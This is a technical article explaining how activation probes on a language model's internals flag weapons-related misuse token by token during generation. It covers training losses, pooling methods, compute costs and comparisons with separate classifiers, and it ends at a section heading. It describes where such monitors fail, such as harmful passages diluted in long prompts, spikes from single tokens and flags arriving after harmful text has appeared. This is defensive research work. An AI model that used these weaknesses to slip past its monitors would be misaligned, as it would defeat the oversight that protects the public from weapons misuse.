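# Activation probes that flag misuse while a language model generates text

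## What an activation probe is and why it costs so little

An activation probe is a small classifier that computes a score from a language model's activations, the numbers the model produces internally while it processes text. Developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have studied probes as a way to detect misuse, such as a user asking for help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or a model starting to write such help. A probe uses only these activations, which the model has to compute anyway, so it needs very little extra computation compared with a second language model that must process the whole conversation again.

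Many studies use probes only on the user's prompt, before the model answers, and fewer use them to score the answer as the model generates it. The probe works the same way in both cases, but a good result on prompts does not show that it can catch a harmful answer partway through.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks, or samples, one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a 600-token answer takes about 600 forward passes. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a Google guide to the company's openly available Gemma 3 models, compares this process to reading a book, where one understands each word from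 the words before it. Because later tokens don't affect how the model processes earlier ones, it can reuse its computations for the earlier tokens and compute only what the newest token requires.

Within a forward pass, each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers that each alter it, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. The vector that leaves a given layer for a given token is called an activation, or hidden state, and its length is the model's width. Ji lists the structure of Gemma 3 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, so each token produces 62 vectors, or 333,312 numbers. The model uses these numbers to choose the next token, and most of them are not needed afterwards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general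 readers, describes them as intermediate computations that are normally "used, then discarded".

Activations contain a lot of information about the text. To continue a text sensibly, a model has to compute something that reflects the text's subject, language and purpose, including whether a chemistry question concerns oven cleaner or a nerve agent. Probing relies on the activations encoding such distinctions in a form that a very simple classifier can detect.

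### From an activation to a probability

The simplest probe is linear. Let *h* be the activation, a vector of *d* numbers. The probe holds one weight for each of those numbers, which together form a vector *w*, and one constant *b*. Its output is

p = σ(w·h + b), where w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weighted sum plus the constant is the logit, the probe's raw score. The sigmoid function σ converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88 and a logit of −4 becomes 0.018. A real probe uses thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same for a toy model of width three. If h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1, 0.5, 1.5) and b = −2, the logit is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1, and the probability of misuse is about 0.73.

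Developers find *w* and *b* by running labelled examples through the model and adjusting the probe until the probe's scores fit the labels. The model itself stays unchanged. *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the logit measures how far an activation lies along it. A linear probe can therefore work only if a flat boundary separates most harmful cases from most harmless ones. Training a probe to give a sensible score at every token requires additional techniques, which the next section describes.

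Probes vary in how much of the model they read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's current system, describes a linear probe fitted to the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes probes that read a single layer from the middle of the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) uses a small neural network instead of a weighted sum, and reads the final layer at the last token of the prompt. Even this comparatively large probe has 12.6 million parameters, or 0.16% as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it is attached to.

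### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The operator sets a probability threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives. A detection rate means almost nothing without the matching false positive rate, because a classifier can detect every harmful text by flagging all texts.

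A misuse filter needs a very low false positive rate because nearly all traffic is harmless. Out of a million harmless requests, a filter with a 1% false positive rate flags 10,000, while one with a 0.1% rate flags 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the same traffic also contains 100 harmful requests and that either filter catches 90 of them. Then about one flag in 112 is correct at the 1% rate, compared with about one in 12 at the 0.1% rate. The higher rate also denies answers to 9,000 more legitimate requests if every flag blocks an answer, or adds 9,000 unnecessary reviews if every flag goes to a human.

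Researchers therefore compare classifiers at thresholds that produce few false positives. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and then measure how many attacks get through. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study of probes on prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic and measure performance only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds using a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with the most weight on false positives. Keeping false positives low is hard in their domain, cyberattacks, because a malicious request can look very much like the work of someone defending a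 network, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

Scoring during generation makes this demand even stricter. One flag anywhere in an answer is enough to stop it, so a long answer gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an answer of 607 tokens (the average in one sample of Anthropic's traffic) would trigger at least one false alarm about 45% of the time. Scores on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so this calculation overstates the risk, but the risk is still why nobody flags an answer based on a single high-scoring token.

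### From measuring instrument to monitor

Probes were used to study neural networks before they were used as filters. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) investigated what happens between a network's input and output, at a time when the networks they studied were mostly image classifiers. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer and measured how well it predicted the correct label. The probes did not influence the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block before the output. A linear classifier could thus predict the correct label more easily from deeper layers, even though nothing in the training required this of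 the intermediate layers.

Alain and Bengio also pointed out that a probe can test whether any layer holds information about any factor for which labelled examples exist, even if the network wasn't trained to predict that factor. Later researchers applied this idea to language models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) lists probes for truthfulness, deception and "sleeper agents", which are models with a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. A probe for misuse can be trained in the same way, using examples labelled for misuse.

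The standard for success changed when probes went from research instruments to misuse filters. Researchers use probes to support claims about what a network represents, but a probe's accuracy can mislead them because even random transformations can make data easier to separate. In one experiment by Alain and Bengio, probes on an untrained network cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. An operator who wants a filter doesn't need to know why the probe works or whether the model uses the information. The operator needs the probe to give the right answer on live traffic, including traffic from people trying to get past it, which researchers never had to worry about.

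### The price of a second model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the training. One remedy is to add a separate classifier that detects harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this type. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what content is and isn't permitted, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train two more language models as classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read the answer as it was generated, gave a score after each token and stopped the answer once the score passed a threshold.

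An early prototype of the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was useful only for experiments. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one they guarded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a set of automated attacks, this version reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

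That last figure is an estimate based on prices, not a measurement of hardware use. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from production traffic, with an average of 19,323 tokens in the prompt and 607 in the answer, and applied Anthropic's public price per token to everything the model and the classifiers would have to process. For simplicity, they assumed that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete. Most of the classifiers' estimated cost comes from reading the prompts, which made up about 97% of the tokens they had to read and which the guarded model had already processed.

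A more capable monitor costs more to run, and Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with one as capable as the model it guards could double the bill. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues mentioned that their synthetic data could also be used to train linear probes as an alternative. However, they thought it unclear whether methods based on a model's internals could be as robust as separate classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then used an early version of the same data to test the idea.

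### Counting the operations

The saving can be worked out with simple arithmetic. A weighted sum of *n* numbers takes *n* multiplications and about *n* additions, so a linear probe that reads every layer needs roughly

2 × layers × width

operations per token. For a full language model, the usual rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, which gives about 8 billion for a classifier with 4 billion parameters.

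Cunningham, Wei and colleagues apply this to a probe on Gemma 3 27B, with Gemma 3 4B as the separate classifier. They assume that the 27B model has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations for the probe and about 21,000 times as many for the separate classifier. Those dimensions are wrong. The printout that Ji gives for Gemma 3 27B shows 62 layers and a width of 5,376. (The 4,096 may come from a vector of that size used inside each layer's attention step.) With the documented dimensions, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations, and the separate classifier needs about 12,000 times as many.

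The result hardly depends on the model. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the successor, Gemma 4 31B, has 60 layers and the same width. Its probe therefore takes 645,120 operations.

| Classifier | Layers × width | Operations per token | Cost of a 4-billion-parameter classifier relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer of Gemma 3 27B | 1 × 5,376 | 10,752 | about 744,000 times |
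| Probe on all layers, dimensions assumed by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | 46 × 4,096 | 376,832 | about 21,000 times |
| Probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, documented dimensions | 62 × 5,376 | 666,624 | about 12,000 times |
| Probe on all layers of Gemma 4 31B | 60 × 5,376 | 645,120 | about 12,400 times |
| Separate classifier, 4 billion parameters | – | about 8 billion | 1 |

The correction nearly halves the probe's advantage. But even if the corrected factor were a hundred times too high, the separate classifier would still need more than a hundred times as much compute as the probe. By the same rule of thumb, the guarded model needs about 54 billion operations per token. The probe adds about 0.001% to that, while the separate classifier adds about 15%. The rule also leaves out the part of a language model's work that grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute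 the separate classifier needs on long conversations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues could not publish the dimensions of Anthropic's models, so they gave illustrative overheads of 0.1% for the probes that use the least compute and 0.6% to 25% for separate models of various sizes. By the Gemma count, 0.1% overstates the probe's overhead.

Moving data on modern chips often takes longer than computing with it, so the number of arithmetic operations only partly determines how long a program takes to run. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations than to save them and load them back from ordinary memory. The low figures above depend on the probe running on the same hardware as the model and reading each activation in place. A linear probe suits this because its sum over all layers can be built up one layer at a time.

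Probes need little compute because they reuse the model's activations, but this also limits their use. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a customer who reaches a model through an API cannot add a probe. And as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* points out, a probe is tied to the internal geometry of one version of a model, whereas a classifier that reads text can in principle monitor any model that produces text.

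### Why the score arrives early

A probe also saves time. In the forward pass that processes the latest token, the model computes activations and then the probabilities for the next token. The probe uses only those activations, so its score for the text so far is ready at about the moment the next token is sampled. A separate classifier can process a token only after the model has generated it, and it must run the token through its own layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count this as at least one forward pass of delay.

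This advantage applies mainly to scoring answers because, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues observe, a small separate classifier can read the prompt in parallel with the main model and finish without delaying the first word of the reply.

Khatri and colleagues compare the delays using two formulas. With external filters, the total delay is the time taken by the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus two trips across the network. A probe runs alongside the model, so the total delay is the longer of their two times. In the paper's tests, the probe took under 1 millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. The first formula assumes that the response filter waits for the complete answer. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier already scored answers as they appeared, so the formula overstates the delay of a well-built external system. Khatri and colleagues also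 argue that a probe can cut off a harmful answer early, but their probe read only the end of the prompt, and they did not test it on an answer in progress.

When a score crosses the threshold, the operator's software can stop the answer, pass the exchange to a larger classifier for a second opinion, or log it for later review. If the answer must be stopped, even a short delay matters. During tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question, but the cause was a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Stopping immediately may still be too late, because harmful text can appear before the flag. Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each one the output classifier had blocked, at the token where its score first passed the threshold.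 In 117 cases, the text a user would already have seen was harmful.

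## How a probe is trained to score every token

A probe that monitors an answer in progress has to score every token, but training data usually has only one label per exchange (a prompt and its answer). The label is 1 if the exchange contains harmful content and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't show where the harm begins. Developers therefore have to decide how to apply one label to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

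### One label for many prefixes

Suppose two exchanges have the same prompt, and both answers open with the same paragraph introducing laboratory safety. Exchange A then explains how to make a nerve agent, so it is labelled 1, while exchange B goes on to discuss fume cupboards and is labelled 0. At each token of the shared opening, the model has processed the same text, so its activations are identical and the probe has to give both exchanges the same score.

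Binary cross-entropy is the standard loss (training penalty) for a classifier that outputs a probability. If p is the predicted probability of harm, the loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when the label is 0, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. If developers apply this loss at every token, using the label of the whole exchange, each token of the opening adds −ln p from A and −ln(1 − p) from B, and the sum is smallest at p = 0.5. More generally, the loss is smallest when p equals the share of harmful exchanges among all those that start this way, for example 0.25 if one in four turns harmful.

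A score of 0.5 is a fair forecast of how such an exchange will end only if real traffic has the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the training data. Half the prompts in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' training set were harmful, whereas nearly all real traffic is harmless. An operator also doesn't need a forecast to stop a harmful answer. The paragraph on laboratory safety is harmless whatever follows it, and scoring it at 0.5 makes it hard to distinguish from suspicious text.

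One remedy is to label every prefix separately. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes how this was done for Qwen3Guard-Stream, an external classifier that checks text as it is generated. The classifier's developers generate several continuations from each prefix, estimate the prefix's risk from the share of continuations that are unsafe, and check the result with a language model. This takes a lot of computation. At ten continuations per prefix (a number chosen for illustration), a 607-token answer would require 6,070 continuations, and a model would have to judge each one.

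In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues still train the probe on labels for whole exchanges, but they average its logits over neighbouring tokens and give the most suspicious positions the most weight in the loss. During generation, they use a running average instead.

### Averaging logits over 16 tokens

Let z_t be the probe's logit for token t. During training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace it with the mean of the latest 16 logits:

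z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

Averaging the logits over a window of 16 tokens reduces false alarms from isolated tokens but delays detection slightly. If harmless tokens have a logit of −4 and one of them gets +10 by accident, that token alone would have a probability of harm above 0.9999. The average over a window that contains it is (10 − 15 × 4) / 16 ≈ −3.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.04. A real harmful passage raises many neighbouring logits at once. If its tokens have a logit of +3, the average rises above zero once the window contains ten of them.

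For a linear probe, averaging 16 logits gives the same result as scoring the average of the 16 activations. Averaging logits does not limit how much one token can contribute, so a single logit above 60 would outweigh fifteen at −4. Averaging probabilities instead would let each token add at most 1/16 to the average.

The loss leaves out the first 15 positions of an exchange because the 16-token window isn't full yet. For a training text shorter than 16 tokens, the probe averages all the tokens and makes a single prediction.

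### Weighting the loss towards suspicious positions

The second change concerns how much each position counts. The loss for an exchange with label y is

L = Σ_t a_t × BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ),

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy and both sums run over all positions from the sixteenth on. The weights a_t are a softmax of the averaged logits, which means that they are positive, add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the logit. The temperature τ controls how concentrated they are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest logit, and a very large one weights all positions equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set τ to 1.

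In a harmful exchange with three positions whose averaged logits are −4, −4 and +3, the exponentials are 0.018, 0.018 and 20.09, so the third position carries about 99.8% of the weight. Its loss is only 0.05, because the probe already scores it as harmful. The first two positions have a loss of 4.02 each, although the probe correctly scores them as a harmless opening. An unweighted average gives a loss of 2.69, nearly all of it from the opening, and training on it would push up the opening's scores. The weighted loss is 0.056, so training changes the probe very little.

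If the exchange is harmless instead, the +3 score is a false alarm with a loss of 3.05. An unweighted average reduces the loss to 1.03, while the weighted average is 3.04. The heavy penalty is appropriate because one false flag can block the rest of an answer.

The same weights largely solve the problem of the shared opening. If the weights are treated as constants, the push on a position's logit equals its weight times the gap between the predicted probability and the label. An opening position at −4 in the harmful exchange is pushed upwards by 0.0009 × 0.98, or about 0.0009. In a harmless exchange with three positions at −4, each has a weight of one third and is pushed downwards by 0.33 × 0.018, or about 0.006. The downward push is 6.7 times as strong, so the opening's score settles well below 0.5.

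Weighting tokens by the logit's absolute value would not work. If the probe confidently and correctly scored the first tokens of a harmful exchange as harmless, those tokens would get large weights, and the loss would heavily penalize the correct scores.

### The running average used during generation

While the model generates an answer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, or EMA:

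E_t = α × (new score) + (1 − α) × E_{t−1}.

With α = 0.5, the newest token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. Updating E requires storing only its previous value, whereas a sliding window requires a buffer of recent scores. The paper gives convenience as the reason for the switch. The researchers did not try training with an EMA, because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

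Suppose α is 0.5, E starts at 0, and the scores are probabilities. Four tokens with scores of 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 give averages of 0.025, 0.49, 0.27 and 0.16. A second sequence with scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 gives averages of 0.05, 0.43, 0.66 and 0.78. With a threshold of 0.6, only the second sequence triggers a flag. Ranking by the highest single score would put the first sequence above the second, since 0.95 is more than 0.9.

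A smaller α smooths the scores more but makes the average react later. If the average E is at 0 and every new token scores 0.9, E passes 0.5 after two tokens with α = 0.5 and after eight with α = 0.1. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with co-authors from Anthropic, uses α = 0.1.

When an answer is stopped at the first smoothed score above the threshold, only its highest smoothed score determines whether it is flagged. An operator should therefore set the threshold from the highest scores of harmless answers, not from their typical token scores. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) sets its threshold this way in its tests of early detection, but its calibration set contains only 28 safe answers, so a single false alarm amounts to a rate of 3.6%. To set a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an operator needs at least a thousand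 harmless answers, and preferably many thousands.

Other monitors take the maximum when they compute the score. *TRACE* (2026) explains that the streaming score of Kelp, a probe from Alibaba Group, is the highest probability of harm so far. TRACE's own score is a cumulative risk that cannot fall as the answer continues.

### What each choice contributes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices with probes on Claude Sonnet 4. They trained on about a quarter of the exchanges they had collected for external classifiers, and adding more did not improve the probe. They labeled each exchange with a probability from a large classifier, though labels of zero or one worked about as well. Both kinds of label describe a whole exchange, so neither solves the prefix problem.

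The test set had about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the testers had contributed to the training data. The researchers compared attack success rates (the share of attacks that obtained harmful content without triggering a flag) at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat.

The probe without smoothing or softmax weighting had the highest attack success rate. Adding either one lowered the rate, and adding both lowered it the most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through. A probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every probe on fewer layers let through more.

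The combined method also did better than two losses from the first Constitutional Classifiers paper. One, the cumulative maximum, uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This matches how a streaming classifier works, but it is hard to train because the loss corrects only the highest-scoring position. The other starts with ordinary per-token predictions and gradually shifts to the cumulative maximum during training.

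These results show which probes catch more attacks, but not which catch them sooner. An attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, which the paper notes may make the attack success rate look too low. The researchers also compared the variants on the same attacks used to calculate the 1.4% figure, which may slightly favour the chosen settings.

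Detection also depends on what the probe reads within each layer. A layer changes a token's vector in two steps: attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the MLP, processes each token separately. In experiments by He and colleagues, probes fitted to the outputs of these steps gave consistently better detection than probes fitted to the vector that carries the accumulated result from layer to layer. Attention outputs worked best for biology and MLP outputs for chemistry.

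### Noise, keywords and training data

The softmax weighting depends on the probe's own scores, which are meaningless at the start of training. The *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that a token that scores high by chance then gets a large weight, which amplifies the noise. Ant Group's team therefore weights each token in proportion to exp(β × p_t / T), where p_t is the predicted probability, T is a temperature, and β grows from 0 to 1 as the predictions spread out. Early in training, β is close to 0, so all tokens count about equally.

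Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the change also limits one token's weight to at most e^(1/T) times another's. At T = 1 that limit is about 2.7, whereas the original formula gives a ratio of about 1,100 for logits of +3 and −4. T therefore has to be well below 1 for the harmful label to have little effect on harmless openings.

He and colleagues argue that weighting by softmax or taking a maximum lets a few tokens determine the score, so a harmless expert discussion can trigger a flag because it names a pathogen. Adding harmless scientific texts to the training data, as Anthropic had done, did not remove these errors. He and colleagues keep the averages over 16-token windows but train on the mean of the eight highest in each exchange. A harmless exchange then has a low loss only if even its eight most suspicious windows score low. A second penalty, applied only to harmless exchanges,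 grows when the scores of suspicious windows differ widely. Applying it to harmful exchanges made detection worse, since harmful content can occur in several separate places.

At a false positive rate of 1%, this method raised the detection rate by 35.55% relative to strong streaming baselines. On a measure that emphasises low false positive rates, it beat the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points on chemical weapons, depending on the model, and by at most 1.1 points on general high-stakes conversations.

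The reason for this gain is less clear. In He and colleagues' formula, a new window ends at every token, so neighbouring windows share up to 15 tokens. A single token with a logit of 100 among tokens at −4 raises the mean of all 16 windows that contain it to 2.5, so the top eight windows can all owe their high scores to that one token. The second penalty does discourage such a spike in a harmless exchange, because the raised windows differ sharply from the rest.

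A better loss cannot fix training data in which the prompt reveals the label. If every harmful prompt came with a harmful answer, a probe could get a low loss by recognising the prompt, without learning anything about answers. Ant Group's team pairs unsafe prompts both with harmful answers and with refusals or safe alternatives. It also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their vocabulary but differ in intent, so the probe can rely less on keywords.

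### Other ways of combining token scores

Many probes use pooling, which combines all the token scores of a text into a single score. Several pooling methods come from studies of prompts, but software can also update the score from each one as a model writes.

The simplest methods use the linear logit z_t or the probability p_t. The others, as Kramár and colleagues describe them, first pass each activation through a small neural network, which outputs y_t. They then use one or more "heads", each with two learned vectors, v and q. The product v·y_t is the token's value, or score, for that head, and q·y_t determines how much weight the token gets.

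| Method | Score after n tokens | Numbers kept between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_n) / n | 2 (sum and count) |
| Maximum | max(z₁, …, z_n) | 1 |
| EMA probe | highest E_t so far, with E_t = α·p_t + (1 − α)·E_{t−1} | 2 (latest and highest E) |
| Attention probe | per head: Σ exp(q·y_t)(v·y_t) / Σ exp(q·y_t) over all tokens; then the sum over heads | 2 per head |
| MultiMax | per head: the highest v·y_t so far; then the sum over heads | 1 per head |
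| Maximum of rolling means with attention | the attention formula over the latest 10 tokens only; then the highest value so far | products for the last 9 tokens, per head, plus the highest value |

A **mean probe** takes little compute to train because each text reduces to one average activation. Its weakness is that averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. For example, a 10,000-token text might contain a 20-token harmful passage with a logit of +6 per token, while every other token has a logit of −4. The mean is (20 × 6 − 9,980 × 4) / 10,000 = −3.98, which gives a 1.83% probability of harm, compared with 1.80% for a text with no harmful tokens. The 20 tokens would need logits of almost 2,000 to bring the mean to zero, whereas the average over a 16-token window inside the passage is +6. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the mean probe missed nearly every attack hidden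 in a long prompt.

During generation, each new token also changes the mean less as the answer gets longer. After 500 harmless tokens scoring −4 each, the model would have to write 667 harmful tokens scoring +3 each before the mean reached zero.

Taking the maximum token score keeps the signal from a short passage but also makes the result sensitive to any stray token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared pooling methods for recognising conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Maximum probes did fairly well on one medical dataset, possibly because specific words indicated the stakes. But across all the datasets, mean, softmax and attention probes did best, and a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly.

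That seems to contradict the result from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, whose mean probe did worse than the smallest separate model in their comparison. The results probably differ because of the texts used. McKenzie and colleagues' texts had at most about 4,000 tokens, and the seriousness of a situation often depends on the whole conversation, but a jailbreak can hide one dangerous request in a lot of irrelevant text.

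The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues is a forerunner of the weighted loss. It makes one prediction for the whole text from a weighted sum of the token scores. Constitutional Classifiers++ instead weights the loss at each position, so the probe learns to give a usable score at every token. McKenzie and colleagues used a softmax temperature of 5, which spreads the weight more evenly across tokens. For logits of −4, −4 and +3, the third token gets 67% of the weight, compared with 99.8% at a temperature of 1.

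Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the exponential moving average (EMA) probe to fix the dilution in long prompts. They train a mean probe, apply it to each token, and take the highest value of an EMA of the scores, with α = 0.5, which worked best in preliminary experiments. The probe is used on peaks but trained to separate texts by their average, so training doesn't directly penalize a false peak in the middle of a harmless text. The softmax-weighted loss adds that penalty.

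**Attention.** An attention probe learns which tokens deserve weight separately from how harmful they look. At first sight, it seems unsuitable for generation, because each new token changes the weights of all earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that no recomputation is necessary. For each head, the software keeps the current average A and the sum of exponentials Z. When a new token arrives, it computes s = q·y and u = v·y and then updates

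Z_new = Z + exp(s), β = exp(s) / Z_new, A_new = A + β × (u − A).

This works because each new token shrinks the weights of all earlier tokens by the same factor, Z / Z_new, so their relative weights stay the same. The result is an EMA whose α changes with the importance of each token. Suppose two harmless tokens have s = 0 and u = −4, so Z = 2 and A = −4. A harmful token with s = 5 and u = 6 raises Z to 150.4, which makes β 0.987 and the new average 5.87. One more harmless token lowers the average only to 5.80.

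The software stores the logarithm of Z because Z itself can become too large for the computer's number format. Memory use stays constant however long the text is. The method depends on q being fixed, so it doesn't work for probes with several layers of attention. Scoring during generation takes little compute with this method, but Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts and did not study flagging an answer partway through.

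Attention can still dilute a signal in a long text. For example, a text might contain 20 harmful tokens with s = 5 and u = 6, while the rest are harmless, with s = 0 and u = −4. If the text has 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones get 75% of the weight and the probability of harm is 0.97. If it has 10,000 tokens, they get 23% and the probability falls to 0.15. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe "suffers from overtriggering" on long inputs, but their results show this opposite fault. The probe missed most long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts.

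Attention weights can also be hard to learn. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its distance from a set of reference examples, and compares attention with a plain mean of these features over the answer's tokens. Attention did consistently worse. The paper suggests that when harmful examples are rare, training does little to concentrate the weights on the few tokens that matter.

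In **MultiMax** probes, Kramár and colleagues replace each head's weighted average with a maximum, so harmless text cannot dilute a harmful passage. But the score can only rise as the text grows, and longer texts have more chances to contain a high value. Suppose that the scores of harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about −1.5 in a text of 100 tokens, −0.15 in 10,000 and +0.9 in a million. A threshold that works on short texts will therefore produce false alarms on long ones, as happened with some MultiMax probes in the paper's tests. Each head's maximum can also come from a different token, so the sum can combine high values from unrelated parts of a text.

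The **maximum of rolling means with attention** averages over a sliding window of tokens before taking the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used plain averages over 40 tokens, while Kramár and colleagues use attention-weighted averages over 10 tokens, with ten heads. If the ten tokens get equal weight, averaging reduces the standard deviation in the example above from 1 to 0.32, and the highest value among 10,000 tokens drops from −0.15 to about −2.8. A harmful passage of ten tokens or more keeps its full score. The method can miss harm spread so thinly that no stretch of ten tokens looks suspicious. Its false alarms still increase with length, but more slowly.

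### Searching for a better design

Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical run, this lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.003. Choosing a better design lowered the error much more, from 0.064 in a typical run of the linear mean probe to 0.025 in a typical run of the best design.

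Part of that gap may come from the training settings. On 12 public datasets, the same team's linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier, had reached 0.944 in earlier work, and the attention probe reached 0.975. The researchers attribute the linear probe's low score to settings tuned for much larger probes.

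The researchers also automated the search for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe, and one large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. That run closed about half the gap between the attention probe's test error and a perfect score.

An early candidate was a reinvention of MultiMax that used learned weights for the heads instead of a simple sum. The final design computes several values for each token, multiplies each by a learned gate that can shrink it towards zero, and keeps both the highest and the lowest value in the text. It could also run during generation, because the running maximum and minimum each require storing one number.

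Some of the search's early progress probably came from lucky random starts, and the improvement on test data was smaller than the search scores had suggested. Late programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers trace to a prompt that asked for crazy suggestions. They also resampled their training runs to compare the search's final design with their hand-made probe, which uses the maximum of rolling means. The hand-made probe had the lower error 51% of the time.

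## Comparisons with separate classifiers on fixed test sets

Probes take almost no compute to run, but an operator also needs to know how much misuse they miss compared with a separate classifier. The simplest test is to run both on the same stored texts. Three of the studies introduced above did this, and four others did so for more general kinds of harm. Of these four, *ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) and *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attached small networks to a language model to score every token of an answer. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) and *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on prompts alone.

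In the table, the host is the model whose activations the probe reads.

| Study | Text classified | Host | Domain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham, Peng and colleagues | Prompt only | Largest model of the Claude 3 Sonnet family | Biological weapons | Smaller fine-tuned models of the same family |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | Prompt only | Llama 3.2 3B and two others | Toxicity, general harm | WildGuard, Llama Guard and others |
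| Ermellino and colleagues | Prompt only | Models of up to 3 billion parameters | Policy violations, toxicity, prompt injection | Existing guardrails |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Whole text, one score | Llama 3.3 70B | High-stakes situations | Prompted and fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models |
| Cunningham, Wei and colleagues | Prompt and answer, token by token | Claude Sonnet 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Two fine-tuned classifiers, one from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
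| Xuan and colleagues | Prompts and existing answers, token by token | Gemma 2 9B and four others | General harm | LlamaGuard3, WildGuard, GPT-4 and others |
| Li and colleagues | The host's own answers, token by token | Qwen3-8B and nine others | General harm | RoBERTa, LlamaGuard3, ShieldGemma and others |

Google DeepMind's comparison of probes with Gemini models belongs with its tests on unfamiliar data, which a later section covers.

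### What a fixed test can measure

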